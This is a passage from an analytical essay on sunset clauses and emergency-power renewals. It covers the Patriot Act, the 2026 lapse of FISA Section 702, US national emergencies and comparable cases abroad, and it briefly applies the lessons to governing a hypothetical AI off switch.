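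The new law restored the powers but restricted bulk collection. As Liu explains, each request for records now had to use a "specific selection term", such as a person, an account or a device, but not a whole state or phone company. This limited the scope of requests much better than requiring records to be "relevant", because a judge can check whether a request names a person without guessing what might later prove useful.

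A special rule covered telephone records in terrorism cases. If Alice had called Bob and Bob had called Charles, an order based on Alice's number could produce the records of both calls. The government had to show reasonable suspicion linking Alice's number to a foreign power engaged in international terrorism, or to its agent.

The reform had mixed results. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the number of call and text records collected under the new rule rose from more than 151 million in 2016 to more than 534 million in 2017. Cato treats this as the opposite of what Congress intended, but the fairer comparison is with the old programme, under which the NSA took nearly every record that certain companies produced. Searches may have grown more than collection did. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the NSA approved only about 300 search terms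 in 2012, but in a later year its staff ran 164,682 terms relating to Americans against its data. One likely reason is that the reform, though it restricted what went into the database, stopped requiring advance approval for searches.

In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of call records collected under the narrower programme, because technical problems had led phone companies to send it some records that it had no authority to receive. By March 2019 newspapers were reporting that the agency might give up the programme.

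### The expiry of 2020 and the savings clause

Both chambers voted to keep the three powers in 2020, but the powers still expired. On 11 March the House passed a bill that would have ended the special rule for telephone records and extended the rest for three years with some new limits. The Senate did not take it up before the 15 March deadline. The next day Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, complained that "critical authorities" had lapsed, and the Senate approved a 77-day extension without debate, as the Congressional Record's *USA FREEDOM Reauthorization Act of 2020* (2020) shows. But the House had left town without voting on the extension. In May the Senate passed an amended version of the House bill and the House asked for talks, but the bill went no further.

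The earlier vote-counting example with 100 members leaves out this kind of failure. A power can lapse even though a majority wants to keep it, because different majorities want different versions of it. If the three powers had been permanent, the same deadlock would have kept them in force.

The deadlock was probably tolerable because the expiry removed only some of the FBI's powers. Under the expiry clause, the affected parts of FISA returned to the wording they had on 25 October 2001, the day before the Patriot Act became law. The FBI could still seek records from the four kinds of business that FISA covered before the Act, and it kept its ordinary powers in criminal investigations.

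The powers also did not end completely. A savings clause in the expiry provision kept them in force for any foreign intelligence investigation that had begun before the sunset date, and for any offence or potential offence that had begun or occurred before then.

Few people had noticed how much of the expiring power could survive through the exception for investigations already under way. *On the Oddity of the Patriot Act Sunset Provisions* (Wittes, 2014) discusses a warning from Michael Davidson, formerly the Senate Intelligence Committee's chief lawyer, that the court could go on issuing Section 215 orders for as long as such an investigation stayed open. Jameel Jaffer of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that it would be "perverse" to let the government turn the exception into a permanent power. Wittes thought the text more or less allowed this, at least for broad investigations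 that last many years. He still expected the government to want a new law, since relying on an expired one would weaken its position in court.

How much of a power survives its expiry date depends on the kind of power. If a fifth of the open investigations close each year, about a third remain after five years, and if each one supports only its own requests, use of the power falls roughly in proportion. But a single open investigation could justify bulk collection of everyone's records. The savings clause would therefore have been far more dangerous in 2015, if Congress had let the powers lapse without banning bulk collection, than it was in 2020.

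On 29 October 2020 the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) told Senators Patrick Leahy and Mike Lee how it was applying the clause. It said the FBI had not used the expired powers in investigations that began after 15 March, and had not relied on presidential authority to do the same things. In older investigations, however, the government had sought and received orders for business records and roving wiretaps "in a limited number of circumstances". The department did not say how many orders there were, so the senators could not tell from its answer whether use of the powers was declining. The answer covered only the FBI, and the department referred the senators elsewhere for other agencies.

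A drafter could limit the damage by giving the savings clause its own end date, perhaps a year after the main one, and requiring officials to publish how many times they use it. Without that count, the use of an expired power can be harder to track than the use of one still in force, because officials no longer face a renewal vote that would make them account for it.

### Berman's paradox and the case against it

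Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that sunset clauses in counterterrorism laws have the opposite of their intended effect. She writes that review fails because the clauses' supporters make inaccurate assumptions about how the world will have changed by the expiry date and overlook the president's outsized role in counterterrorism policy. In her account, the legislators most worried about a harsh law make it easier to pass by insisting on a sunset, and the mistake then becomes entrenched.

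The record up to 2011 closely fits the first half of her argument. The executive branch knew what Section 215 was used for and controlled who else could find out, and Congress kept extending it. The claim that sunset clauses make a bill easier to pass is weaker for the original Act, which passed by a wide margin. It may apply better to the 2006 renewal, when the House was closely divided and new expiry dates for the most disputed powers could have won over some doubters.

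Experience abroad gives her some support. *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (McGarrity, Gulati and Williams, 2013) reports that Australian critics call sunsets the "spoonful of sugar" that gets bad laws through Parliament. Australia attached both a sunset and an independent review to its intelligence agency's power to question and detain people, yet AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that politics would almost certainly decide the renewal whatever the reviewer found. In Britain, ministers' power to restrict terrorism suspects was due to expire in December 2016 after five years, but the House of Commons agreed to continue it without debate, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016).

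Berman wrote before Congress had missed any Patriot Act deadline, and the events of 2015 are hard to reconcile with her conclusion that citizens should reject sunsets. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets* argues that the deadline forced Congress to settle the matter two years after Snowden's leaks, and that the programme might otherwise have survived intact. Just Security credits the deadline and Snowden equally.

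The sequence of events suggests that the ban required both a deadline and public knowledge of bulk collection. Up to 2011, Congress faced deadlines while the public did not know about the programme, and it never restricted bulk collection. In 2014 the public knew, but no deadline was imminent, and the reform bill failed. Congress passed a ban once the public knew and a deadline was close. The appeals court ruling complicates this explanation because it came in the same few weeks and might have ended the programme by itself, though a slower fight through the courts seems at least as likely.

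A better test would compare the expiring powers with a similar law that had no end date. In *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, Lauenroth (2025) attempts something like this with the 2001 and 2002 authorisations for military force. Lauenroth argues that expiry dates would almost certainly have produced a narrower counterterrorism authorisation over time. That is plausible but speculative, and "almost certainly" is too strong given how often Congress extended Section 215 unchanged.

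The Patriot Act shows that American surveillance powers can expire, as some did in 2020, and that legislators can vote to renew powers without knowing what they are renewing, as they did in 2011. But one statute can't show how often sunset clauses work. The Act's ten deadlines were not independent decisions, and without a leak that no drafter could have planned for, the 2015 deadline might well have passed like the earlier ones.

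The lone-wolf provision, the least famous of the three powers, is the closest example of a sunset clause that Congress left unused. In September 2009 the Justice Department acknowledged that no investigation had yet relied on the provision. Congress extended it six more times, always together with the other two powers, and it ended in 2020 because it shared their expiry date.

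## Section 702 and the lapse of June 2026

In June 2026 Congress let Section 702 of FISA lapse, a surveillance power that the intelligence agencies value far more than the three Congress let expire in 2020. Section 702 allows the agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a warrant for each person. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the government has said more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Collection continued after the lapse because permissions that a court had already granted remained valid until March 2027.

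### How the surveillance works

Under the rest of FISA, the government must normally show a judge probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 replaces this requirement with yearly approval of rules. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), a guide for members of Congress, describes the steps.

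The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a "certification" with rules for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep about Americans, and searching the collected messages. The surveillance court reviews these rules and either orders corrections or approves them for up to a year. Officials can then send directives to communications companies, which must help them collect the targets' messages. The court does not approve individual targets, and the government estimates that there were 349,823 in 2025.

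When a target exchanges emails with an American, both sides of the conversation go into the database. An FBI agent can then search for that American by name, email address or phone number without a warrant. The bureau calls this a query. The agent normally needs approval from a supervisor or a lawyer, or from the FBI's deputy director if the search is for a politician or journalist.

Defenders of the practice say that the government may read what it already lawfully holds. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the searches to investigators looking up a suspect's tax returns. The comparison is imperfect because taxpayers send their returns to the government, while Americans whose messages are collected under Section 702 were writing to someone else. The surveillance court has accepted the government's view several times. But in February 2025 a federal district court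 became the first to require a warrant for searches that use Americans' details, subject to the usual exceptions, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* explains. That decision went to appeal.

The FBI has a poor record with these searches. Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, cites an April 2022 surveillance court opinion that reported more than 278,000 improper ones, including searches for 19,000 donors to a single congressional campaign. The bureau's published count of searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The threat of expiry may have helped reduce the searches, but the FBI already had its approval procedures in place when Congress wrote them into law in 2024.

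### What each renewal changed

Section 702 grew out of a temporary law. Congress passed the Protect America Act in August 2007 for 180 days, after the surveillance court had started to insist on approving each target. That law expired in February 2008, and Congress enacted Section 702 in July. It has attached a new expiry date at every renewal since. These were the main ones before 2026:

| Renewal | New expiry date | Main changes |
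|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | None |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Rules for searches, limits on FBI searches, a general bar on "abouts" collection |
| December 2023, in the defence bill | 19 April 2024 | None |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Tighter search rules and a full ban on "abouts" collection, but more companies and subjects covered |

"Abouts" collection means taking messages that merely mention a target, such as an email between two other people that contains the target's address. From 2018 the government could restart it only after notifying Congress, except in urgent cases. The 2024 law barred the government from restarting it.

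The same law broadened collection in other ways. It added the international drug trade to the subjects on which agencies may gather intelligence. It also extended the duty to comply from communications and computing providers to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or that might do so. On its face, this could include a firm that only maintains other businesses' servers. Congress exempted homes, community facilities, restaurants, and places of public accommodation such as hotels, which suggests that the new wording would otherwise have covered them.

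The 2024 law tightened the rules for searching the database but widened what could go into it, so the two sides describe it very differently, and both fairly. A fact sheet from the House Intelligence Committee Democrats credits it with more than 50 reforms that protect Americans and improve the FBI's compliance. Goitein (2026), in testimony to Congress, objected that it let the government demand help from "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. The need to pass something before the deadline also gave the programme's supporters a chance to enlarge it, although expiry dates are usually defended as a chance to cut a power back.

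### Three deadlines in eight weeks

In 2024 Donald Trump urged Congress to "KILL FISA". By March 2026 he was president again and wanted an 18-month extension with no changes, as Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026) reports. Many members of both parties wanted a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' data. An amendment to add one failed in the House in 2024 in a 212–212 tie, and this time the House leadership did not allow a vote on it.

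House leaders tried to pass a long extension in the early hours of 17 April, three days before the deadline. More than a dozen Republicans blocked a five-year bill with modest reforms, and about 20 then joined most Democrats to defeat an 18-month version. Shortly after two in the morning, the House passed a ten-day extension, and the Senate approved it by voice vote later that day, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026).

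On 29 April, a day before the new deadline, the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans and made misuse punishable by up to five years in prison, but it did not require a warrant. To win over Republican doubters, Speaker Mike Johnson had added an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency. The Senate majority leader had repeatedly called that ban unacceptable, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). Congress moved the deadline again, to 12 June. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House bill, according to the Banner and Backbone newsletter *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

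By then a dispute over an appointment had overtaken the one over warrants. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to extend Section 702 unless he withdrew him. On 11 June the House voted 218 to 198 against a three-week extension. A few hours later Trump announced that he would nominate Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as permanent director, but members were already leaving for a recess. The power lapsed the next day.

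Democratic support fell sharply between April and June while Republican opposition barely changed, which suggests that Pulte made the difference. In April, 42 Democrats voted for renewal and 22 Republicans voted against it. In June, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), only seven Democrats voted for the extension and 19 Republicans opposed it. The extension would have passed if eleven members had switched sides. The two bills were not identical, so the comparison is imperfect, but the 11 June vote does not look like a victory for the warrant requirement.

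The appointment did have some bearing on the programme, though. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a strong supporter of Section 702, said that Pulte could in theory search for information on Americans, which he called "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". If the main protection against misuse is approval by officials, it matters a great deal who they are, and a warrant requirement would have made the choice of director less alarming.

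### Why collection continued

Under a transition clause in the 2008 law, any order, authorisation or directive in force when Section 702 ends remains valid until its own expiry date. In March 2026, a month before the original deadline, the surveillance court had approved the government's certification for one year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) concludes that agencies may keep operating under that approval and that the court still oversees them. The repeal therefore had little immediate effect on collection, which could continue for another nine months.

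Some senior members of Congress were less sure of this in June. Himes said the theory had "never been tested in court". Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, thought companies would lose their legal protection against customers' lawsuits, but the clause expressly preserves that protection for any directive still in force. Himes was right about Section 702, but the surveillance court had dealt with a very similar question in 2008. The government had asked the court to make a company obey a directive issued under the Protect America Act. The Act expired before the court ruled, but the court held that the directive was still binding.

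Companies still risk penalties if they refuse to comply with a directive. A company can challenge the directive before the surveillance court, and the government can ask the same court to enforce it. If the company disobeys an order to comply, the court can hold it in contempt.

Unlike the Patriot Act's savings clause, the transition clause has a final date. But because the court approves rules rather than a list of people, the government can probably keep adding targets until that date. A certification also lasts longest after a lapse if the court approves it shortly before the lapse, and officials can plan for that.

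Without a new law, the government will have to go back to seeking individual orders once the certification runs out, with narrow exceptions. It could hardly do so for 350,000 people, many of whom would not meet the legal test. The president might instead act alone. On 6 June the Republican chairmen of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies look for other ways to cover the affected targets and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to fill the gap. An expiry date is a much weaker safeguard if the executive can replace the expired power by decree.

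The transition clause in Section 702 prolongs the government's power, but a similar clause for an AI off switch would let chip owners keep running their hardware free of the controlling body. If chips held permissions to run for a further year when the body's mandate ended, legislators could let the mandate lapse without shutting down the hardware. The body might still try to get around the clause by issuing only very short permissions as the end of its mandate approached.

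### The secret ruling of March 2026

The court decision that keeps the programme running, dated 17 March 2026, is secret. It reportedly concerns filtering tools whose searches agencies did not record as queries. If an analyst filters a foreign target's messages by an American's email address, the result may be much the same as a query for that American. But if the system does not count the search as a query, the approval rules may not apply and the published totals will omit it.

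Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*, reports that Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff have said the ruling concerns analysts' warrantless access to Americans' messages. Macon also writes that the court found the FBI had violated the Constitution, but he seems to have confused this ruling with the 2022 opinion. In April the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, asked the government to publish the ruling within 15 days. The government did not, and it then missed a legal deadline of 13 September for declassifying it, according to Baratta (2026) in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. The text was still secret in early December, so the public does not know the court's reasoning, exactly how the tools work, how many searches went unrecorded or what the court required the agencies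 to change.

This makes the fall in FBI searches less reassuring. Goitein had already warned in January that the bureau did not track all its searches and that the true number might be much higher. Some of the decline is surely real, given its size, but outsiders cannot tell how much. The dispute also shows that any log records only what its designers have defined as an event. Locke Step argues for warrants partly on these grounds. An inspector general was able to find 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, because officials had sworn to written applications that he could check line by line. A query leaves only a log entry, and the use of a filter may not be logged at all.

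### Whether the lapse did harm, and who gained from it

Supporters of the programme had warned for years that a lapse would cripple it. In mid-November Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He had good reason to report any decline, because he was asking Congress to restore the law soon so that companies did not start refusing to comply. A small loss could still have included something important, but his testimony is strong evidence against the more dramatic warnings.

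He also wrote to Congress, with the attorney general and the director of the CIA, that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. That warning is more plausible for March 2027 than for 2026. The old certification was still in force during the lapse, so the lapse did not show what would happen without Section 702.

The same cushion reduced the pressure on Congress. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no hurry to restore the power a month after the lapse. *Senate Democrats Aren't Happy About Trump's Spy Law Ultimatum* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats had thought they were close to a renewal in June, until Trump paused Clayton's nomination. A dispute over personnel again kept the law from returning.

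Reformers nonetheless gained from the delay. In June, Baratta (2026) suggested in *Reclaiming the Majority Is One Way to End Warrantless Surveillance* that Democrats could force fair votes on privacy reform if they won either chamber. In November they won both. Himes then urged Republicans to renew the law before the new Congress met, because a Democratic one would pass "a very different 702". Himes wants the programme renewed, so his warning is good evidence that the lapse had strengthened the reformers' position. Wyden, who has fought for changes for years, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform.

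Much of this was luck. Had Trump chosen a less divisive acting director, the House would probably have passed the three-week extension, and Congress might have agreed on a longer renewal before the election. Because of the expiry date, the programme's supporters were the ones who needed a new law when the two parties fell out over something else, but the date did not create a majority for requiring a warrant.

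### The attempt to use the defence bill

Supporters hoped to renew Section 702 in the last weeks of the outgoing Congress by adding it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said there was not enough time to deal with it separately. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also thought it could be renewed that year only as part of a larger bill. Senator Dick Durbin doubted that any renewal was realistic, and the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee opposed using the defence bill.

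Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026) reports that a coalition of civil society groups objected to the plan in a letter on 12 November. The groups were concerned that members of Congress would have to accept or reject the defence budget and the surveillance programme together, with no separate vote on requiring a warrant. The extension that Congress put in the defence bill in December 2023 supports their concern, since it changed only the expiry date.

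The officials had asked Congress to act by 9 December. At the start of December, negotiators were still working on the defence bill, and party leaders were reportedly considering merging it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. It was still undecided whether either bill would include Section 702. If neither does, the new Congress will have about ten weeks before the certification expires on 17 March 2027.

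## How often emergency powers are renewed

The Patriot Act and Section 702 are famous partly because their renewals were openly contested, so a count across many powers better shows what usually happens when a power is due to expire. The largest single record comes from the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which governs national emergencies declared by American presidents.

### What Congress meant to end

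Before 1976, a president could declare an emergency by proclamation and was not required to end it. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee began studying President Truman's 1950 emergency over Korea, which the government was by then using for the Vietnam War. The committee found three more emergencies still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021). Franklin Roosevelt had declared one in 1933 to close the banks, and Richard Nixon had declared the others over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. Few members of Congress seem to have known about them. The committee identified 470 provisions of law that gave the executive extraordinary powers in an emergency, and each proclamation had activated all of them.

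The 1976 Act made those old powers dormant again and required presidents to name the powers they would use in any new emergency. During the debate, House members added a rule that every emergency ends after one year unless the president continues it. They then passed the bill by 388 votes to 5.

An emergency expires on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress in the preceding 90 days. The president can do this without a vote. Expiry by default is sound, but the person who holds the power also renews it, as President Bush did with his secret surveillance authorisations.

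The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency at any time by passing a resolution in both chambers, without the president's signature, and required the chambers to consider doing so every six months. The Supreme Court removed most of this check in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*. The House alone had used a power in immigration law to overturn an official decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can take such action only through a measure that passes both chambers and goes to the president to sign or veto. This reasoning also invalidated the resolutions in the National Emergencies Act, so in 1985 Congress replaced them with joint resolutions, which a president can veto. Since then, a president who wants to keep an emergency in force can do so unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override the veto.

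### The border emergency of 2019

In early 2019 President Trump wanted $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border. After a 35-day partial government shutdown, Congress gave him $1.375 billion for fencing. He signed the funding bill on 15 February and declared a national emergency the same day to get money that Congress had just declined to give him. The declaration let the Defense Department spend military construction money on the border.

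The House voted 245 to 182 on 26 February to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41 on 14 March. Under the original Act, the emergency would have ended that day. Trump vetoed the resolution on 15 March, and the House failed to override him, with 248 votes in favour, 38 short of two-thirds.

After the two votes failed to end the emergency, Trump renewed it on 15 January 2021, five days before he left office. Joe Biden ended it on his first day as president, and Trump declared it again on the day he returned in 2025.

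POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* notes that Congress has effectively ended only one emergency. That was the Covid emergency, in April 2023. President Biden signed the resolution, but he had already planned to let the emergency end the following month. In February 2026 the House passed *H. J. Res. 72* (2026) to end an emergency declared a year earlier over drugs crossing the Canadian border. That resolution faces the threat of a veto.

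A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress would reverse the default by ending an emergency after 20 days of session unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Under that rule, Trump would have needed a majority in 2019 in a House where 245 members opposed him. A later draft, the *Article One Act* (2026), also restricts what a president may declare after Congress has failed to approve an emergency. Without such a restriction, the president could declare the same emergency again.

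### About 800 renewals and five lapses

The fullest list is the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, which had 91 entries in June 2026. Of these, 47 were clearly still in force and 37 had clearly ended. The other seven are harder to classify, partly because some entries repeat or amend earlier ones. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in force at 48.

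The oldest of the 47 emergencies dates from 14 November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Half are more than eleven years old. Most support economic sanctions on foreigners, who cannot vote against the presidents who renew the emergencies. Presidents have kept some emergencies after removing much of their content. In 2014, for example, President Obama ended the substantive provisions of an emergency concerning Iraq but left the emergency in place, and President Trump renewed it in May 2026.

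Counting the anniversaries on the list gives about 800 renewals and five lapses, if presidents renewed each emergency every year unless the list notes otherwise. That is a refusal rate of about 0.6%. Even the lapses were mostly small matters:

- An emergency over trade with Iran, separate from the 1979 one, lapsed in 1981 after Carter had already withdrawn its prohibitions.
- The swine flu emergency lapsed in 2010.
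- An emergency protecting Russian uranium payments lapsed, and President Obama declared another to do the same job.
- Emergencies over electricity equipment and critical minerals lapsed in 2021.

Three of the five lapsed in the first year of a new presidency. Presidents seem readier to drop an emergency that someone else declared.

The 0.6% figure understates how often emergencies end, because presidents usually revoke them rather than let them lapse. Presidents revoked 31 of the 37 emergencies that have ended. At least four of those revocations came in orders that declared a replacement, but many ended the emergency without replacing it, as when the first President Bush lifted sanctions on South Africa in 1991. Counting every kind of ending, about 4% of emergencies ended in an average year.

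Emergencies ended at a rate of about 7% a year during their first five years and less than 3% a year after that. The drop could reflect a habit of renewal, but it could also occur because emergencies over brief crises end early, leaving those over lasting disputes. The list does not have enough information to tell these explanations apart, and both probably contribute.

Presidents also declare new emergencies faster than old ones end. According to Brennan Center data in WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*, Obama declared 12 in eight years, Trump declared 13 in his first term, and Biden declared 11 in four years.

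### El Salvador's monthly votes

El Salvador's legislature must vote roughly every thirty days on whether to extend the country's "state of exception". It first approved the measure on 27 March 2022, after gangs killed 62 people in a single day, and has not refused an extension since. Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea prórroga el régimen de excepción una vez más* (2026) reports the 57th extension, approved on 24 November 2026 and lasting until 27 December.

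The measure lets police hold people for 15 days without a hearing, compared with 72 hours normally. It also suspends the right to a lawyer and lets the authorities intercept communications without a court order (AP, 2026).

On paper, El Salvador's constitution has a strong sunset clause. Infobae's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba nueva prórroga del Régimen de Excepción en El Salvador* (2026) quotes the rule that a suspension of rights may last no more than 30 days. Legislators may prolong it "for an equal period" by a new decree if the original circumstances continue, and otherwise the rights return automatically. The constitutional court held that nothing in the text forbids successive extensions, so the limit applies to each decree and not to the emergency as a whole. Allowing only one extension would have capped the emergency at 60 days, much like the fixed term of a Roman dictator.

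President Bukele's party dominates the legislature, and the February 2026 extension passed by 57 votes to 1. In a chamber of 60 seats, that would satisfy even the 80% majority Ackerman proposes for long emergencies. His scheme relies on an opposition with at least a fifth of the seats, which El Salvador no longer has. The votes also involve little scrutiny. In August, members waived the usual procedure and voted on the extension request at once, according to Infobae's *La Asamblea Legislativa extiende el régimen de excepción por otros 30 días* (2026).

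Officials credit the measure with a steep fall in murders and more than 1,299 days without a homicide under Bukele, and they warn that the gains could reverse if they lifted it. This makes their case for renewal hard to disprove, because they can cite a quiet month as evidence that the policy works and a violent one as evidence that the country still needs it. The constitution made renewal depend on whether the original circumstances continue, but the government now relies largely on the danger that they might return.

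The fall in killings is an enormous benefit to a country that gangs had terrorised for decades. The policy is popular, so many legislators may be voting as their constituents wish. It has also caused severe harm. By early 2026 the authorities had arrested about 91,300 people, and Bukele has said that 8,000 innocent people were released. AP reports that human rights groups had recorded more than 6,000 complaints and at least 488 deaths in custody.

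As the renewal-interval model would predict, a short term has been no protection here.

### France and Britain

France declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015. The government could maintain it for 12 days on its own, but each extension after that required a new law. Parliament passed six extensions of two to six months each. President Hollande announced on 14 July 2016 that the emergency would end later that month, but an attacker killed 86 people in Nice that evening and Parliament extended it again.

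France's emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after the country enacted a new counterterrorism law. That law gave the authorities milder versions of several emergency powers, such as restricting suspects' movements, closing places of worship and searching homes with a judge's approval. Parliament set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, then extended them, and made them permanent in 2021. Parliament never refused to renew the emergency, and France ended it partly by writing similar powers into ordinary law.

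Britain's temporary terrorism law lasted much longer. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. It let police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. The first version needed renewal every six months. Parliament passed replacement versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. In between, it generally voted every year on whether to renew the law, and it never refused. In 2000 it passed a permanent Terrorism Act instead.

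The Coronavirus Act of 2020 is a more encouraging British case. Most of its temporary powers had a two-year limit, and the House of Commons had to decide every six months whether to continue them. It renewed them each of the three times it voted, but ministers dropped some powers early and let most of the rest expire in March 2022. The Act was less important than its name suggests, because ministers imposed most of England's lockdown rules under a 1984 public health law. That law had no end date, so the main lockdown power remained available for another epidemic after the Coronavirus Act expired.

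### Canada's refusal

After September 11, Canada gave the authorities two new powers. In an investigative hearing, a judge could compel a person to answer questions about terrorism. Preventive arrest let police briefly detain someone to stop a suspected attack and then ask a judge to impose conditions on their release. Both powers would expire after about five years unless the House of Commons and the Senate each voted to extend them.

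In February 2007, Canada's House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against renewing the powers of preventive arrest and investigative hearings. The minority Conservative government wanted to keep them, but the Liberals, who had written the law when they were in office, voted with the other opposition parties against renewal. By then the authorities had never used preventive arrest. They had sought one investigative hearing, over the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight, but never held it.

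After the refusal, governments introduced several bills to bring the powers back, and a Conservative majority government succeeded in 2013. The final Commons vote came nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing and two days after Canadian police announced arrests over a plot against a passenger train. The restored powers were again set to expire after about five years.

Canada went six years without these powers. During that time, Parliament could grant them only by passing a full law rather than a short resolution.

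### An estimate of the refusal rate

The table adds the two American surveillance laws to these cases. A short extension counts as a renewal, and so does the Patriot Act renewal that came a day late.

| Power | Who renews it | Usual term | Renewals | Refusals or failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national emergencies | The president | One year | About 800 | 5 |
| El Salvador's state of exception | Legislature | 30 days | 57 | 0 |
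| French state of emergency, 2015–17 | Parliament | Two to six months | 6 | 0 |
| British temporary terrorism acts, 1974–2000 | Parliament | Six months, later a year | More than 20 | 0 |
| UK Coronavirus Act | House of Commons | Six months | 3 | 0 |
| Canadian anti-terror powers, to 2007 | Both houses | About five years | 0 | 1 |
| Patriot Act powers | Congress | One month to over four years | 9 | 1 |
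| Section 702, to June 2026 | Congress | Ten days to over five years | At least 6 | 1 |

Legislatures renewed these powers a little over a hundred times and failed to renew them three times, a failure rate of about 3%. Excluding El Salvador, the rate is about 6%. Only Canada's legislature plainly refused, since in the American cases most members of Congress probably wanted some version of the power.

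Counting each power once, rather than each vote, gives a much lower renewal rate. Of the seven powers that depended on a legislature, three lapsed because it did not renew them. A single renewal vote will almost certainly pass, but a power that needs many renewals over the years has a fair chance of eventually losing a vote. Seven cases are far too few for a reliable percentage, and Canada is among them because its Parliament refused renewal.

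All three failed renewals happened where the executive did not control the legislature. Canada had a minority government, and in 2020 and 2026 American leaders could not get both chambers to agree on a text in time. In El Salvador, France and Britain, the governing party or a broad consensus carried nearly every vote. Refusal is rarest when the president who holds the power also decides whether to renew it. An AI off switch whose three bodies renewed their own mandate would therefore have the weakest arrangement in the table.

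Who had to win the vote mattered more than the size of the majority required. In 2019, majorities in both chambers of the US Congress could not end the border emergency. A smaller share of the Canadian House of Commons was enough to end two powers, because the government had to win the vote to keep them. Requiring a legislature's active approval seems more useful than raising the threshold, at least where an opposition still exists.

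Information about how emergency powers were used had a limited effect on whether legislators renewed them. Canadian legislators knew that the authorities had barely used their powers, which made the powers easier to give up. But the parliamentary committees that reviewed those powers had recommended keeping them, so better information did not settle the vote. Congress kept extending the lone-wolf provision despite knowing that nobody had used it. Information is more likely to matter when it reveals something alarming, as Snowden's leaks did, and when the people who learn it have the votes to act.

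Fear also affects whether powers are renewed. Canada refused to renew its anti-terrorism powers more than five years after September 11, but restored them within days of new attacks and arrests. France had announced an end date for its state of emergency but dropped it after the attack in Nice.

### The powers that ended quietly

These estimates share a serious bias, because few historians study powers that lapse quietly.

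Suppose a country creates 100 temporary powers. Sixty lapse on their first expiry date without anyone noticing, and the other 40 are each renewed ten times before they end. A scholar who studies only those 40 will find 40 endings across 440 expiry dates, a rate of 9%. The true rate is 100 endings across 500 expiry dates, or 20%. A scholar who studies only the powers still in force will find no endings.

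Even congressional researchers sometimes cannot easily tell that an emergency power has lapsed, so few others will notice or study such lapses. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service listed the status of three emergencies as unknown because it had found no notice modifying, continuing or revoking them. One of these, a 1996 emergency that released animal feed grain from a disaster reserve, is missing from the Brennan Center's list. The service's table of emergencies in effect also included the one over electricity equipment, which under the Act should have ended months earlier because it had no renewal notice.

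Two powers outside the National Emergencies Act also ended quietly, according to the same history. A 1970 law let the president control wages and prices for about three years, and it expired automatically in 1974. The other was a standby power in the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950, which let the president or Congress declare an emergency if an enemy attacked the United States or seemed about to. Of all these powers, it is the closest to an unused AI off switch. It ended in June 1974, at the height of the nuclear age, because the House Rules Committee failed to send a renewal bill to the floor.

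## Cross-country studies of emergencies and democratic decline

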